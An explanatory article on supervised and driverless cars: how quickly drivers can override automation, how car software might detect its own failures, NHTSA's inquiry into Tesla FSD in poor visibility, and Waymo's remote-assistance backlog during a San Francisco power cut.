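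No experiment has timed every step of a driver's override, but three cover parts of it. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues filmed drivers on a test track as they approached an object that the car would not avoid (*Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, 2021). Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues used a simulator in which the car's steering went wrong on bends (*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, 2020). Wang and Zhou studied takeovers on real roads.

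| Step | What the researchers timed | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | From the object first coming into view to a visible sign of surprise (Pipkorn and colleagues) | 3.5 seconds |
| Understand and decide | From surprise to the start of steering, with the object hidden for most of that time (Pipkorn and colleagues) | 6 seconds |
| Act | From taking over to the largest turn of the wheel in the first correction (Mole and colleagues) | 0.6 seconds |
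| Regain stable control | From the system switching off to the end of the conflict with the vehicle ahead (Wang and Zhou) | 2.1 seconds |

These times show that an override continues after the driver touches the brake. They come from different situations, so adding them up wouldn't give the length of a real override.

Wang and Zhou reviewed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following traffic. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. The researchers measured the danger by time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, its minimum was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds before it began to recover.

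Most of these takeovers weren't close calls. The lowest time to collision after a takeover had a median of 8.7 seconds. But in a separate set of safety-critical cases, there were 323 in which the car was rapidly closing in on a vehicle ahead, and in 40% of those the time to collision dropped below 2 seconds after the takeover. The data include only drivers who took over, so they can't show how many failures drivers missed.

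### Takeovers with and without a request

Drivers take over about 0.58 seconds faster on average when the car requests it, according to the experiments in the meta-analysis that compared takeovers with and without a request. In a handful of studies, drivers took over about 1.4 seconds faster when the request used sound or vibration than when it was only visual.

Other conditions affect takeover time more than whether the car issues a takeover request. Zhang and colleagues found that holding a phone or other device adds 1.33 seconds to takeover time. People regain control a full second faster on their second attempt than on their first. This is a reason to be careful with laboratory averages, because many drivers will never have practised the emergency they meet on the road.

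A takeover request also has to come early enough for the driver to act. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two real cars in situations where the steering system reached its limits. The takeover alerts came 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before the cars left the lane. Hardly anyone could respond in that time, so these were effectively silent failures.

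Drivers who get less warning tend to react faster but take over less safely. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes research in which people reacted fastest with three seconds of warning and most safely with seven. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* found that quicker reactions came with harsher control of the car and poorer takeovers, because drivers hadn't had time to take in the traffic around them.

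In a silent failure, the driver has to detect the problem as well as respond to it. Mole and colleagues made the simulated car drift off course at different rates and recorded how close it was to leaving the lane when the driver took over. If *F* is the number of seconds until the car would leave the lane with nobody acting, the average time remaining at takeover was:

*M* = 0.33 + 0.36*F*

When the car would leave the lane in 3 seconds, drivers took over after about 1.6 seconds and had 1.4 left. When it would take 6 seconds, they took over after about 3.5 and had 2.5 left. So a slower failure gives drivers more time, but they use nearly two-thirds of the extra time before they act.

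When the drivers had no extra task, they took over before the car left the lane in every recorded case, but they knew a failure was coming because every 15-second trial contained one. When they also had to count letters they heard, they took over with about 0.1 seconds less remaining and turned the wheel about 12% less. Most of the variation in timing was between attempts by the same person, so a driver who has caught one failure quickly may not be as quick next time.

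Drivers supervising a car also tend to act later than people driving it themselves. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, found that people responded to hazards later and with less time to spare when a hands-off supervised system was on. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites earlier research with similar results for braking, and another study in which distracted drivers strayed out of their lane more often after the steering failed without warning.

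### An example in metres

Suppose a self-driving car is doing 108 km/h (67 mph), or 30 metres a second, when a stopped lorry comes into view 150 metres ahead, and the car doesn't slow down. Once the driver brakes hard on a dry road, the car slows by 7 metres per second every second and needs another 64 metres to stop.

The table uses the 2.72-second average for a driver who gets a takeover request as soon as the lorry appears. It adds 0.58 seconds if the driver gets no request and 1.33 seconds if the driver is holding a phone.

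| Driver | Time before braking | Distance before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a takeover request | 2.72 seconds | 82 metres | Stops 4 metres short |
| Gets no request | 3.30 seconds | 99 metres | Hits the lorry at 49 km/h |
| Gets no request and is holding a phone | 4.63 seconds | 139 metres | Hits the lorry at 98 km/h |

In this example, the 0.58 seconds saved by the request is enough to prevent a serious crash. The reaction times are averages, though, so many drivers would need longer. The example also assumes that the driver who gets no request starts reacting as soon as the lorry is visible. A driver who expects the car to stop for the lorry might wait.

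### Drivers who saw the hazard and still hit it

In a test-track study by Victor and colleagues, 21 drivers hit an object they were looking at, which shows how dangerous that wait can be. The participants all worked for Volvo, but not on automated driving. They had been supervising the car for only 30 minutes, at up to 70 km/h, when the vehicle ahead swerved and revealed a balloon car or a bag of rubbish about 60 metres away. They had roughly three seconds to avoid it.

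In the first of three experiments, the car braked by itself. Only six of the 30 participants steered away from the obstacle, one of them before the car braked. All the crashes happened in the other two experiments, which had 76 participants in total and in which the car neither braked nor gave a warning.

Neither training nor holding the wheel prevented every crash. In the third experiment, participants had classroom training about a week beforehand on the system's limitations, including objects in the lane. Half of them also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of those 30 crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who didn't have to. Pipkorn and colleagues analysed the films and found that the requirement didn't make people steer any earlier either.

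What people expected the car to do mattered much more. One participant had been about to steer around the bag but thought the car would do it. Of the 46 people who said they had trusted the car to handle the situation, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 with low trust did. The high-trust group started steering 1.10 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.91 seconds for the low-trust group. At 70 km/h, that is 21 metres away instead of 37. (The researchers asked about trust afterwards, so the crash itself may have affected the answers.)

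Pipkorn and colleagues suggest an explanation based on looming, the way an object seems to grow as it approaches. A person driving manually brakes or steers when the object grows faster than they expect. Someone who wrongly believes the car will brake expects to get quite close to the object first, so they react later even if they are watching the road.

Some of these people might have acted sooner on a real road. They knew they were in an experiment, there was a safety driver in the back, and a few said afterwards that hitting the object probably wouldn't have been dangerous. But they had only half an hour to learn to trust the car, whereas an owner may have had years. A takeover request can remove the confusion about who should act. In a related test-track experiment, 17 drivers received a request before the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal roadworks. All of them took over well in advance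 and none crashed, although roadworks are a different hazard from a bag in the lane.

Wang and Zhou's road data suggest that many drivers notice when the car isn't responding as they would. The researchers used a model of how people brake to predict how quickly a car should close in on the vehicle ahead, then compared this with its actual closing speed. The faster the car closed in relative to the model, the more likely the driver was to switch the system off in the next quarter of a second. The comparison only slightly improved predictions of when this would happen, so drivers must also respond to other things.

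### Mountain View and Tempe

Two fatal crashes in March 2018, which the NTSB reconstructed from vehicle data, show whether and how drivers used the time they had to override the car.

In Mountain View, California, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane towards a concrete barrier between the highway and an exit ramp. It began moving left about seven seconds before the crash. During the last three seconds it sped up from 62 to 71 mph, because it was no longer following a slower vehicle. The car detected no hands on the wheel for the last six seconds, and the driver didn't brake or steer. The NTSB concluded that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone.

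Six seconds is more than twice the average takeover time in the meta-analysis. An attentive driver could probably have steered back into the lane, so this crash is better evidence about inattention than about the limits of human reactions. The driver also had no warning that Autopilot had mistaken the space between the lanes for a lane.

In Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car with a safety driver killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. The software kept reclassifying her but never identified her as a pedestrian. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid reacting to false alarms. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

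The car detected the pedestrian long before it alerted the safety driver. She had been looking down and looked up about a second before the crash. She took the wheel almost at the moment of impact and braked only afterwards. Someone watching the road might have had several seconds to react, but the alert came too late for a driver who relied on it.

### A driver who turned the wheel

A former head of Uber's self-driving division wrote in The Atlantic in April 2026 about a crash in his Tesla. He was driving his children through residential streets in the San Francisco Bay Area with FSD on and his hands on the wheel. He had used the system for about three years without a serious problem.

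During a turn, the steering wheel jerked one way and then the other, and the car slowed unexpectedly. The driver turned the wheel to take over, but the car hit a wall. He had a concussion and a stiff neck, his children were unhurt, and the car was a write-off.

He says he doesn't know exactly what the system was doing, and his memory of the crash is hazy, so he relies partly on what his son saw. FSD may have been heading for the wall, leaving him too little time to prevent the crash. Or it may have been correcting itself when his steering made things worse. Both may have contributed. His account isn't enough to blame the software, but it does show that an expert with both hands on the wheel may not be able to prevent a crash by taking over, and may not know afterwards whether taking over helped.

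### When an override makes things worse

Drivers can also switch the system off by accident. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* includes interviews with Tesla users. One found it hard to show Autopilot that their hands were on the wheel without disengaging it, because the car checked attention by requiring a small turning force and treated a slightly larger one as an override. Another explained that if FSD jerks the wheel while the driver is holding it, the driver's grip will switch FSD off.

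An accidental override is dangerous if the driver doesn't realise that they are now driving. Researchers have seen people in cars with several levels of automation think the system was on when it was off. Drivers could also think the system is off when it is on, especially where one control cancels only part of it. A driver might turn the wheel and think they have taken over completely while the car is still controlling its speed.

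A driver who deliberately overrides the car can still do the wrong thing. One participant in Victor and colleagues' first experiment was asleep when the car reached the obstacle. The car stopped by itself, but when the researchers asked the participant to press the brake, the participant pressed the accelerator instead. Other drivers may brake hard for something the car was already handling and get hit from behind, or swerve into a lane they haven't checked.

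### Tesla's Automatic Collision Evasion

In September 2026 Tesla released Automatic Collision Evasion, a feature that can override the driver. Teslarati reports that it switches on FSD by itself in two situations. The first is when a frontal collision is imminent and braking alone may not prevent it. The car can then steer, brake or accelerate around the hazard, but only on highways, below 85 mph, when the road isn't slippery and the car detects no pedestrians or cyclists. The second is when the driver seems inattentive, for example while reaching into the back seat, or seems to have switched off FSD by accident.

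The accelerator has no effect during the manoeuvre, and light braking won't cancel it. The driver has to turn the wheel firmly to take back control. When the danger has passed, the car chimes and returns control to the driver. The feature requires Tesla's Hardware 4 computer and an active FSD purchase or subscription, and both FSD and automatic emergency braking must be enabled.

There is a good case for the feature, because a computer can start steering while a driver is still working out what has happened, and the worst moment often comes after the driver takes over. In the lorry example, a car that recognised the danger at once could steer around it during the first 99 metres. The feature could also help with accidental overrides. On 28 September an owner posted a video that he said showed FSD switching itself back on just as he was about to hit a kerb.

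Ignoring light braking also makes sense if the driver is panicking or has only rested a foot on the pedal. Braking lightly in the middle of a swerve could leave the car in a worse position than either steering or stopping would. Carmakers have long sold systems that add braking force when the driver isn't braking hard enough, so there is precedent for a car doing more than the driver asks.

The strongest reason for caution is that Automatic Collision Evasion relies on FSD, which may be what failed. If FSD hasn't recognised a stopped lorry, Automatic Collision Evasion may not recognise it either, and so may fail to avoid it. In 97 of the 323 rapid-closing cases that Wang and Zhou reviewed, the recorded data on the vehicle ahead were missing, late or inconsistent with the video. Most of those cars may not have been Teslas, however, and the recordings don't reveal the cause.

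The car also has to guess why the driver switched FSD off. If a driver takes over because FSD is making a mistake, it could switch itself back on. The driver would then have to overpower it, possibly after a light press of the brake had done nothing. A driver who doesn't know about the feature may think the car is malfunctioning and fight a manoeuvre that would have saved them.

As with alarms, even very rare false activations could outnumber useful ones. Manually driven Teslas with active safety have one major collision every 2.18 million miles, so if the new feature wrongly activated once every million miles, there would be about two false activations for every major collision it might prevent. The feature could still be worthwhile if most false activations were harmless, but an unexpected swerve at highway speed is riskier than an unnecessary chime. One owner's video can't show how often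 the feature helps or activates by mistake. Tesla would need to publish both numbers, along with the number of crashes in which a driver was trying to cancel the feature's action.

### When is an override worth having?

An override adds safety only if it prevents more crashes than it causes. Suppose that once every 100,000 miles, a car makes a mistake that would cause a crash, and the driver intervenes in time to prevent 90% of these crashes. Suppose also that mistaken overrides cause one crash every million miles. With a driver able to intervene, there would be two crashes every million miles instead of ten.

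Now suppose the car improves until it would crash only once every 10 million miles by itself, while the less attentive driver catches half of its mistakes and causes as many crashes as before. Over 20 million miles, the driver's overrides would prevent one crash and cause 20. The car would be about ten times safer if the driver couldn't override it.

These invented numbers illustrate why leaving out the pedals could be sensible in a driverless car but reckless in a supervised one. A Cybercab passenger isn't watching the road and may not know how to drive, so a steering wheel might do more harm than good. That argument depends on the car being safe enough without one, which Tesla's small robotaxi record doesn't establish. Even a very safe driverless car should let passengers request a stop, because they may notice smoke or a medical emergency that the car can't detect.

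In a supervised car, overrides are most useful when a failure develops slowly and visibly. If the car enters the wrong lane at 20 mph or hesitates at a green light, the driver usually has time to understand the problem and correct it. Trained drivers dealt with more than 2,000 failures in Tesla's European tests.

If a company relies on the driver to override failures that leave too little time to react, the override does little more than shift the blame to the driver. The drivers of the two cars that gave about half a second's warning technically had a chance to take over, and a log might later record that they responded too late. For failures like these, the car has to warn the driver several seconds earlier or avoid the crash itself.

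## Can the car tell that it is about to fail?

A car can warn its driver several seconds before a failure only if it detects the problem that early. It is often enough to detect that a failure has become much more likely, without predicting exactly what will go wrong. Engineers have several ways to do this, and each misses failures that another might catch.

### Blocked and dazzled sensors

The simplest method is to check whether the sensors are working. The computer can confirm that each camera is sending pictures at the normal rate, then check the pictures for problems. Low sun turns part of a picture solid white, and fog weakens the contrast. Mud on the lens shows up as a patch that stays the same while everything around it moves.

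The car can handle some of these problems by itself. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, NHTSA gives the examples of wipers for ordinary rain, headlights for darkness, and a camera adjusting its exposure to a bright light. Airborne dust is harder because the car can't remove it.

It is also hard to decide when a picture is too poor to drive by. Suppose a camera's view is 50 degrees wide and 30 degrees high. A lorry 2.5 metres wide and 4 metres high, 150 metres ahead, fills about a thousandth of the picture. Glare covering 1% of an otherwise clear picture could hide the lorry completely. The check therefore has to account for where the glare is as well as how much there is. But if it reacts to every small white patch, it may warn the driver repeatedly on a sunny day.

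### Limits on operating conditions

A company can also list the conditions in which its system tends to fail and program the car not to drive itself in them. The car then checks its map, clock, speed and rain sensor against the list.

Calculating the sun's position can give a much earlier warning of glare than a camera check. The position depends only on the place, date and time, so a car that knows its route could calculate that it will face low sun after the next bend. A camera check would detect the glare only once the sun was shining into the lens.

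This method works only if someone has already identified the failure condition. Waymo restricted where its cars could drive after some had driven into standing water and onto closed freeway lanes. The car also has to recognise that it has reached one of its limits, which is easy for a speed limit and much harder for an unmapped construction zone. And the method gives little protection to a system with few limits. According to one of the Tesla posts that NHTSA quotes in its letter, FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions".

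### Disagreement between sensors

Besides cameras, many driverless cars have radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. If the radar detects something solid where the camera software reports an empty lane, at least one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down before it determines which.

Suppose the camera software misses one stopped vehicle in 1,000 and the radar misses one in 100. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same vehicle once in 100,000 times. But if a tenth of the camera's misses happen in conditions that also make the radar miss, both miss it about once in 9,200 times. A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. For example, glare affects cameras but not radar, while thick fog can affect both cameras and lidar.

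A second sensor also causes false alarms, since radar can pick up strong echoes from bridges and metal signs. Elon Musk has given a similar reason for removing radar from Tesla's cars. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), he wrote to the site's editor that cameras had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise". He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone but said no such radar existed at the time, and the editor replied that it did.

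Musk was arguing about how to get the best overall picture of the road. Even if ordinary radar made that picture slightly worse on average, it could still help detect when the cameras had missed something, if its false alarms were rare enough.

A car can also compare its own estimates from one moment to the next. The Uber test car in Tempe kept changing its classification of the woman crossing the road, which was an early sign that something was wrong.

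### The software's own confidence

Most software that identifies objects on the road uses neural networks, which are programs that learn from large numbers of examples. For each object, a typical network calculates a score *z* for every category it knows, such as "car", "pedestrian" and "cyclist". It then converts the scores into numbers that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ) / (e^(*z*₁) + e^(*z*₂) + … + e^(*z*ₙ))

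The network that classifies objects gives each possible label a score, and the highest score is its confidence. For example, it might label an object "pedestrian" with 97% confidence. The car could warn the driver or slow down whenever the confidence falls below some threshold.

But 97% confidence doesn't necessarily mean a 97% chance of being right. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the network is correct:

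P(correct | confidence = *c*) = *c*

Among 1,000 objects that a calibrated network classifies with 90% confidence, about 900 classifications are correct. If only 800 are, the network is overconfident.

Researchers often measure calibration by sorting predictions into groups with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found a calibration error of 16.5 percentage points in a network that sorted photographs into 100 categories. They reduced it to 1.3 points by dividing all the network's scores by the same number before converting them to probabilities. This lowered the network's confidence without changing its predictions.

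Good calibration isn't enough to detect failures, though. A network that is right 99% of the time and always gives 99% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the 1% of cases where it is wrong. A driver has the same problem with an average safety figure. To signal failures, the confidence has to be lower when the network is wrong than when it is right.

### Handing over the least confident 2%

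Suppose a car's software judges once a second whether the road ahead is clear. Over 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours of driving, it is right 99% of the time and makes 1,000 errors. The car hands control to the driver in the 2,000 moments (2%) when the software's confidence is lowest. The number of errors that remain depends on how many of the 1,000 fall in those moments.

| How well low confidence identifies errors | Errors handed over | Errors that remain | Error rate in the other 98,000 moments |
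|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 20 | 980 | 1.00% |
| Fairly well | 600 | 400 | 0.41% |
| Very well | 900 | 100 | 0.10% |

In the middle row, handing control to the driver in 2% of moments removes 60% of the errors. But the driver gets no warning of the other 400 errors, which come about once every four minutes. Most of these would be harmless, as most failures are, but the driver couldn't tell which ones.

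If the 2,000 moments came singly, the driver would also have to take over every 50 seconds on average, and 1,400 of those handovers would be unnecessary. Handing over more moments would catch more errors, but usually with diminishing returns, because the car would hand over the most obviously doubtful ones first.

A driver needs a few seconds to take over, so a car that hands over control only when its confidence drops may do so too late. It would have to predict the drop several seconds ahead.

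### Why confident errors escape

A confidence threshold flags only low-confidence classifications, so it misses errors that the network makes with high confidence. The network's confidence comes from the same calculation as its classification, so if the side of a white lorry produces nearly the same scores as a bright sky, the network will classify it as sky with high confidence.

A network like the one above also divides its confidence only among the categories it has learned. If an object fits none of them, the scores must still add up to 1, and one category may score much higher than the rest.

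The most dangerous case may be an object that the software never detects. If the car misses a stopped lorry, the lane appears empty in its records, with no low-confidence detection to signal a problem. The car can catch this kind of error only if it also estimates its confidence that the lane is empty.

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 vision-language models, a newer kind of software that answers questions about images in ordinary sentences. They used 19,200 driving images and 17 settings, including damaged images and questions with no image. The models often gave plausible answers based on general knowledge or the wording of the question, even when the image was degraded or missing. A fluent description of the road is therefore weak evidence that the model has detected what is there. The study tested question-answering and didn't measure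 how often any car on sale makes such a mistake.

A car can identify everything correctly and still do the wrong thing. Some of the Waymos that passed school buses in Austin had correctly stopped for them, then calculated that they should move out of the way. Checking how confident the car was in its object recognition wouldn't have caught that fault.

### Scenes unlike the training data

A car can also compare the current scene with the examples its software learned from. A neural network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, and similar pictures usually produce similar lists. If the current list is far from every list the training pictures produced, the scene is probably unusual. Engineers can also train several networks separately and have the car check whether they disagree. The networks tend to agree on familiar scenes because they learned from the same kind of examples, and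 are more likely to differ on unfamiliar ones.

A network's confidence can be misleading. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) found in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that confidence became less reliable as test data became less like the training data. Good calibration on familiar data didn't guarantee good calibration on unfamiliar data. Groups of separately trained networks stayed the most reliable, but they also got worse.

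A detector of unusual scenes can raise false alarms and miss real dangers. It will flag a lorry painted like a watermelon if the car has never encountered one, even though the car only has to avoid hitting it. It may miss the danger on an ordinary commute into the sun, which can resemble thousands of training examples even when glare hides a stopped car.

Carmakers publish few figures on how well any of these methods work in their cars. Wang and Zhou's road recordings often lacked reliable data on the vehicle ahead in dangerous cases, which suggests that missed vehicles are a real problem. A federal inquiry into Tesla's FSD provides more direct evidence of what happens when a car has to detect that it can't see well.

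### NHTSA's inquiry into FSD

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, leaving FSD to detect the road ahead with cameras alone. At the same time, it introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to recognise when the cameras can no longer work properly and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of an estimated 2.41 million cars on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. Just Auto, a trade publication, describes an engineering analysis as a step NHTSA must complete before it can pursue a recall.

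The new inquiry covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars from model years 2016 to 2026. NHTSA is investigating whether FSD detects poor visibility caused by conditions such as glare, fog and dust, and whether it warns drivers early enough to respond.

By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, including one that killed a person and another that injured someone. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either didn't detect common conditions that were impairing its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and NHTSA said that in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The car could therefore have both missed an obstacle and failed to warn the driver that it might be missing things.

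The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, but Tesla didn't submit its report until 27 June 2024, seven months later. Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. Even in those three, an earlier alert could still have come too late to prevent the crash. Tesla's conclusion also implies that the update would have made no difference to the other six. NHTSA said the evidence raised concerns about both the original system and the updated one.

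The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and incident labelling prevented it from consistently identifying and analysing crashes with FSD active. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. It is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars are evidence that the warnings can fail, but not of how often they do. Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles on FSD, but nobody has published how many of those miles were in glare or fog, so the crash rate in those conditions is unknown. The count also leaves out drivers who avoided a crash, so it can't be used to work out how often the system warned drivers successfully.

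According to Digital Trends, one driver said that FSD didn't slow down in fog for a moving train at a railway crossing, and that he swerved only at the last moment. The incident may be one of NHTSA's nine, so it can't be counted as extra evidence.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July

In a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026, NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was having trouble detecting hazards, or that they were responsible for intervening.

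The seventh request covers the whole process from the first sign of poor visibility to the driver taking control. For each condition that makes FSD hand over control, NHTSA asked how long it takes:

- from when the fog, dust or glare first comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognising it until the system decides whether to keep driving
- from first detecting it until the driver gets an alert
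- from the alert until the system disengages

NHTSA also asked what the car does with its brakes and steering during the handover, and which conditions the system can't recognise. The last question is particularly important for silent failures, because faster alerts won't help if the system can't recognise the condition.

A car can travel a long way during a short delay. Suppose a car is doing 30 metres a second when a dust cloud comes into view. If the system takes two seconds to recognise the dust and another second to alert the driver, the car covers 90 metres before the driver hears anything. If the driver then takes the average time to take over, the car covers another 82 metres before they brake or steer.

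NHTSA also asked how Tesla sets the threshold for an alert. It requested the number of correct detections, missed detections and false alarms for two versions of the software, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. It asked how many training and test examples show fog, glare or dust, and requested ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe. Too few examples of dust, for instance, could explain why a system detects glare better than dust.

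NHTSA also asked Tesla about every update since April 2023 that reduced false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they caused, and whether any of those updates led to more missed detections. Drivers dislike a car that slows down for no reason, so Tesla has a strong incentive to reduce false alarms. If Tesla did this simply by raising the threshold for an alert, the car would ride more smoothly but would also warn less often when it really couldn't see.

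In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked Tesla why, and requested any tests of the change's effect on safety. It also asked how far away FSD can detect objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and direct sunlight, and how many miles Teslas have driven each month in each driving mode.

For every relevant crash, Tesla has to list the visibility alerts the driver received and the time between the last alert and the crash. The request covers crashes in which FSD was active at any time in the 15 seconds before impact. In its public safety figures, Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active within five seconds of impact, so the inquiry could include crashes that those figures leave out.

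The request that got the most attention concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had given to NHTSA earlier in the investigation. NHTSA says the document appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using only cameras, and asked for the tests and internal messages behind it. Electrek argues that it almost certainly contains Tesla's analysis of cases where radar detects things cameras miss. That is a reasonable guess from the title, but the document isn't public, so it can't yet be used as evidence that Tesla knew of a safety gap.

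### Tesla's answer so far

Tesla's main public answer is that it has improved the cameras. On an earnings call in April 2025, the company said it had developed "direct photon-counting", which it claimed eliminates the loss of performance in glare. NHTSA asked for a technical description, test results and a list of the cars that have it. Even if the claim is correct, the technique would help much less with thick dust or fog, which block or scatter light before it reaches the camera.

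The letter gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to reply, with penalties for not replying of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million. On 5 August Tesla asked for six more weeks to find and compile the material for eight of the requests. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September. They include the requests about "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and the reduction of false alarms. The answers about detection delays and conditions the system can't recognise were still due in August.

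Both deadlines have passed, but by early December 2026 no public reply from Tesla had appeared, and there was no news of a recall or of NHTSA closing the case. Tesla may have replied confidentially, as it did earlier in the inquiry. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), Tesla requested confidentiality for one entire response, so there was no public version. Tesla also requested confidentiality for material on 22 reported incidents in *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), and on eight more in a letter of the same title (2026). Companies have legitimate reasons to protect their designs, but the secrecy prevents owners from checking how well the warnings work.

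NHTSA's inquiry is still open, and the agency could conclude that the cars have no defect and close the case, or it could seek a recall. Until then, a driver can't safely assume that FSD's cameras are working properly just because the car hasn't given an alert.

### Giving notice or stopping

In a supervised system, the driver can, at least in principle, notice what the system misses. Conditional automation allows the driver to look away, so the car has to detect when it is reaching the limits of its operating conditions and issue a takeover request early enough for the driver to respond.

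Under UN Regulation 157, which covers conditional automation that keeps a car in its lane, a car whose driver doesn't respond to a takeover request normally has to wait at least ten seconds before it begins a fallback stop, though it can begin at once after a severe failure. Ten seconds is much longer than the average takeover, but the driver gets that long only if the car detects the problem ten seconds ahead. If a stopped lorry comes into view 150 metres away, a car travelling at 30 metres a second will reach it in five seconds, so the car has to handle that kind of emergency itself.

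A driverless car has no driver to warn, so if it detects a serious fault, it has to make a fallback stop, ideally by pulling over somewhere safe. If it is only uncertain, it can slow down or request help from remote staff, who usually answer a question about the scene or suggest a path while the car does the driving.

A car with remote assistance still has to detect its own uncertainty, because the staff can help only when the car sends a request. They can also be wrong, as one was about the school bus in Austin. And the car must wait for an answer, possibly in the middle of a junction.

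### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across large parts of the city and affected as many as 130,000 electricity customers, according to Fortune (2025). Videos showed Waymo robotaxis standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Waymo suspended its service that evening.

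Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff before crossing, and the power cut caused a sudden rise in these requests. The backlog delayed replies, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

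Tesla (2026) told California regulators in a filing that Waymo had admitted receiving more requests than its staff could handle. As a competitor, Tesla had an interest in emphasising this, but it is consistent with Waymo's own account. Tesla added that its own cars completed all their rides without interruption, but those cars used driver assistance, so each had a human at the wheel who could decide when to cross.

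A few extra requests can quickly overwhelm remote staff. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and 50 remote staff, who each take half a minute to answer a request. Together, they can answer 100 requests a minute. Normally each car sends one request every half hour, so about 33 arrive each minute and cars get answers almost immediately.

Suppose a power cut makes each moving car send a request about every seven minutes, or 0.15 a minute. The fleet would send 150 requests a minute if every car kept moving. Cars waiting for an answer don't send new requests, so the queue grows until about 667 cars are moving and sending 100 requests a minute. The other 333 are stopped, and each request takes more than three minutes to resolve. If a less cautious setting halved each car's request rate, the fleet would send at most 75 requests a minute and the queue would nearly disappear.

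Remote help has a weakness, which is that hundreds of cars can need it at the same time for the same reason. Stopping when unsure may be safe for one car, but 300 cars doing so can block a city's streets. Axios points out that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block emergency crews after an earthquake, flood or fire. The power cut also affected mobile phone networks, which could make remote help harder to reach when more cars need it.

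An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car's request separately.

Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. According to Smart Cities Dive, it later began updating the fleet's software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. A car with data showing that the whole district has lost power should send fewer requests for help with dark traffic lights. But it will also cross more junctions without a human check, and a mistake at one of them could injure someone rather than just cause a delay.

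## Which disclosures change what drivers do?

A carmaker that knows when its system tends to fail still has to tell drivers in a way that changes how they drive. It can do this before they use the system, while they are driving, or after something has gone wrong.

| Disclosure | When the driver gets it | Example for sun glare |
|---|---|---|
| List of limits | Before using the system | A line in the manual about low sun and cameras |
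| Training | Before using the system | A film of the car missing a stopped lorry in glare |
| Live display | While driving | A symbol showing that glare is affecting the front camera |
| Explanation | After a failure | A message that low sun hid the vehicle ahead |

Ideally, a disclosure would make drivers more careful where the system is weak, leave their behavior unchanged where it is strong, and help them take over more successfully, even months later. Few experiments measure all of these effects, and many measure only how much people say they trust the system.

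### A list of limits before use

In 2013, Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems published the most useful experiment on written descriptions of a system's limits, which Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes. They studied adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance from the vehicle ahead but leaves the steering to the driver. In a simulator, 51 people drove the same 56-kilometre motorway route three times within six weeks.

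Everyone used the same system, but each group read a different description of it. One group of 17 read a correct account that included the situations the system couldn't handle. Another group read an idealised account that left those problems out, and the remaining 17 read about problems that never occurred.

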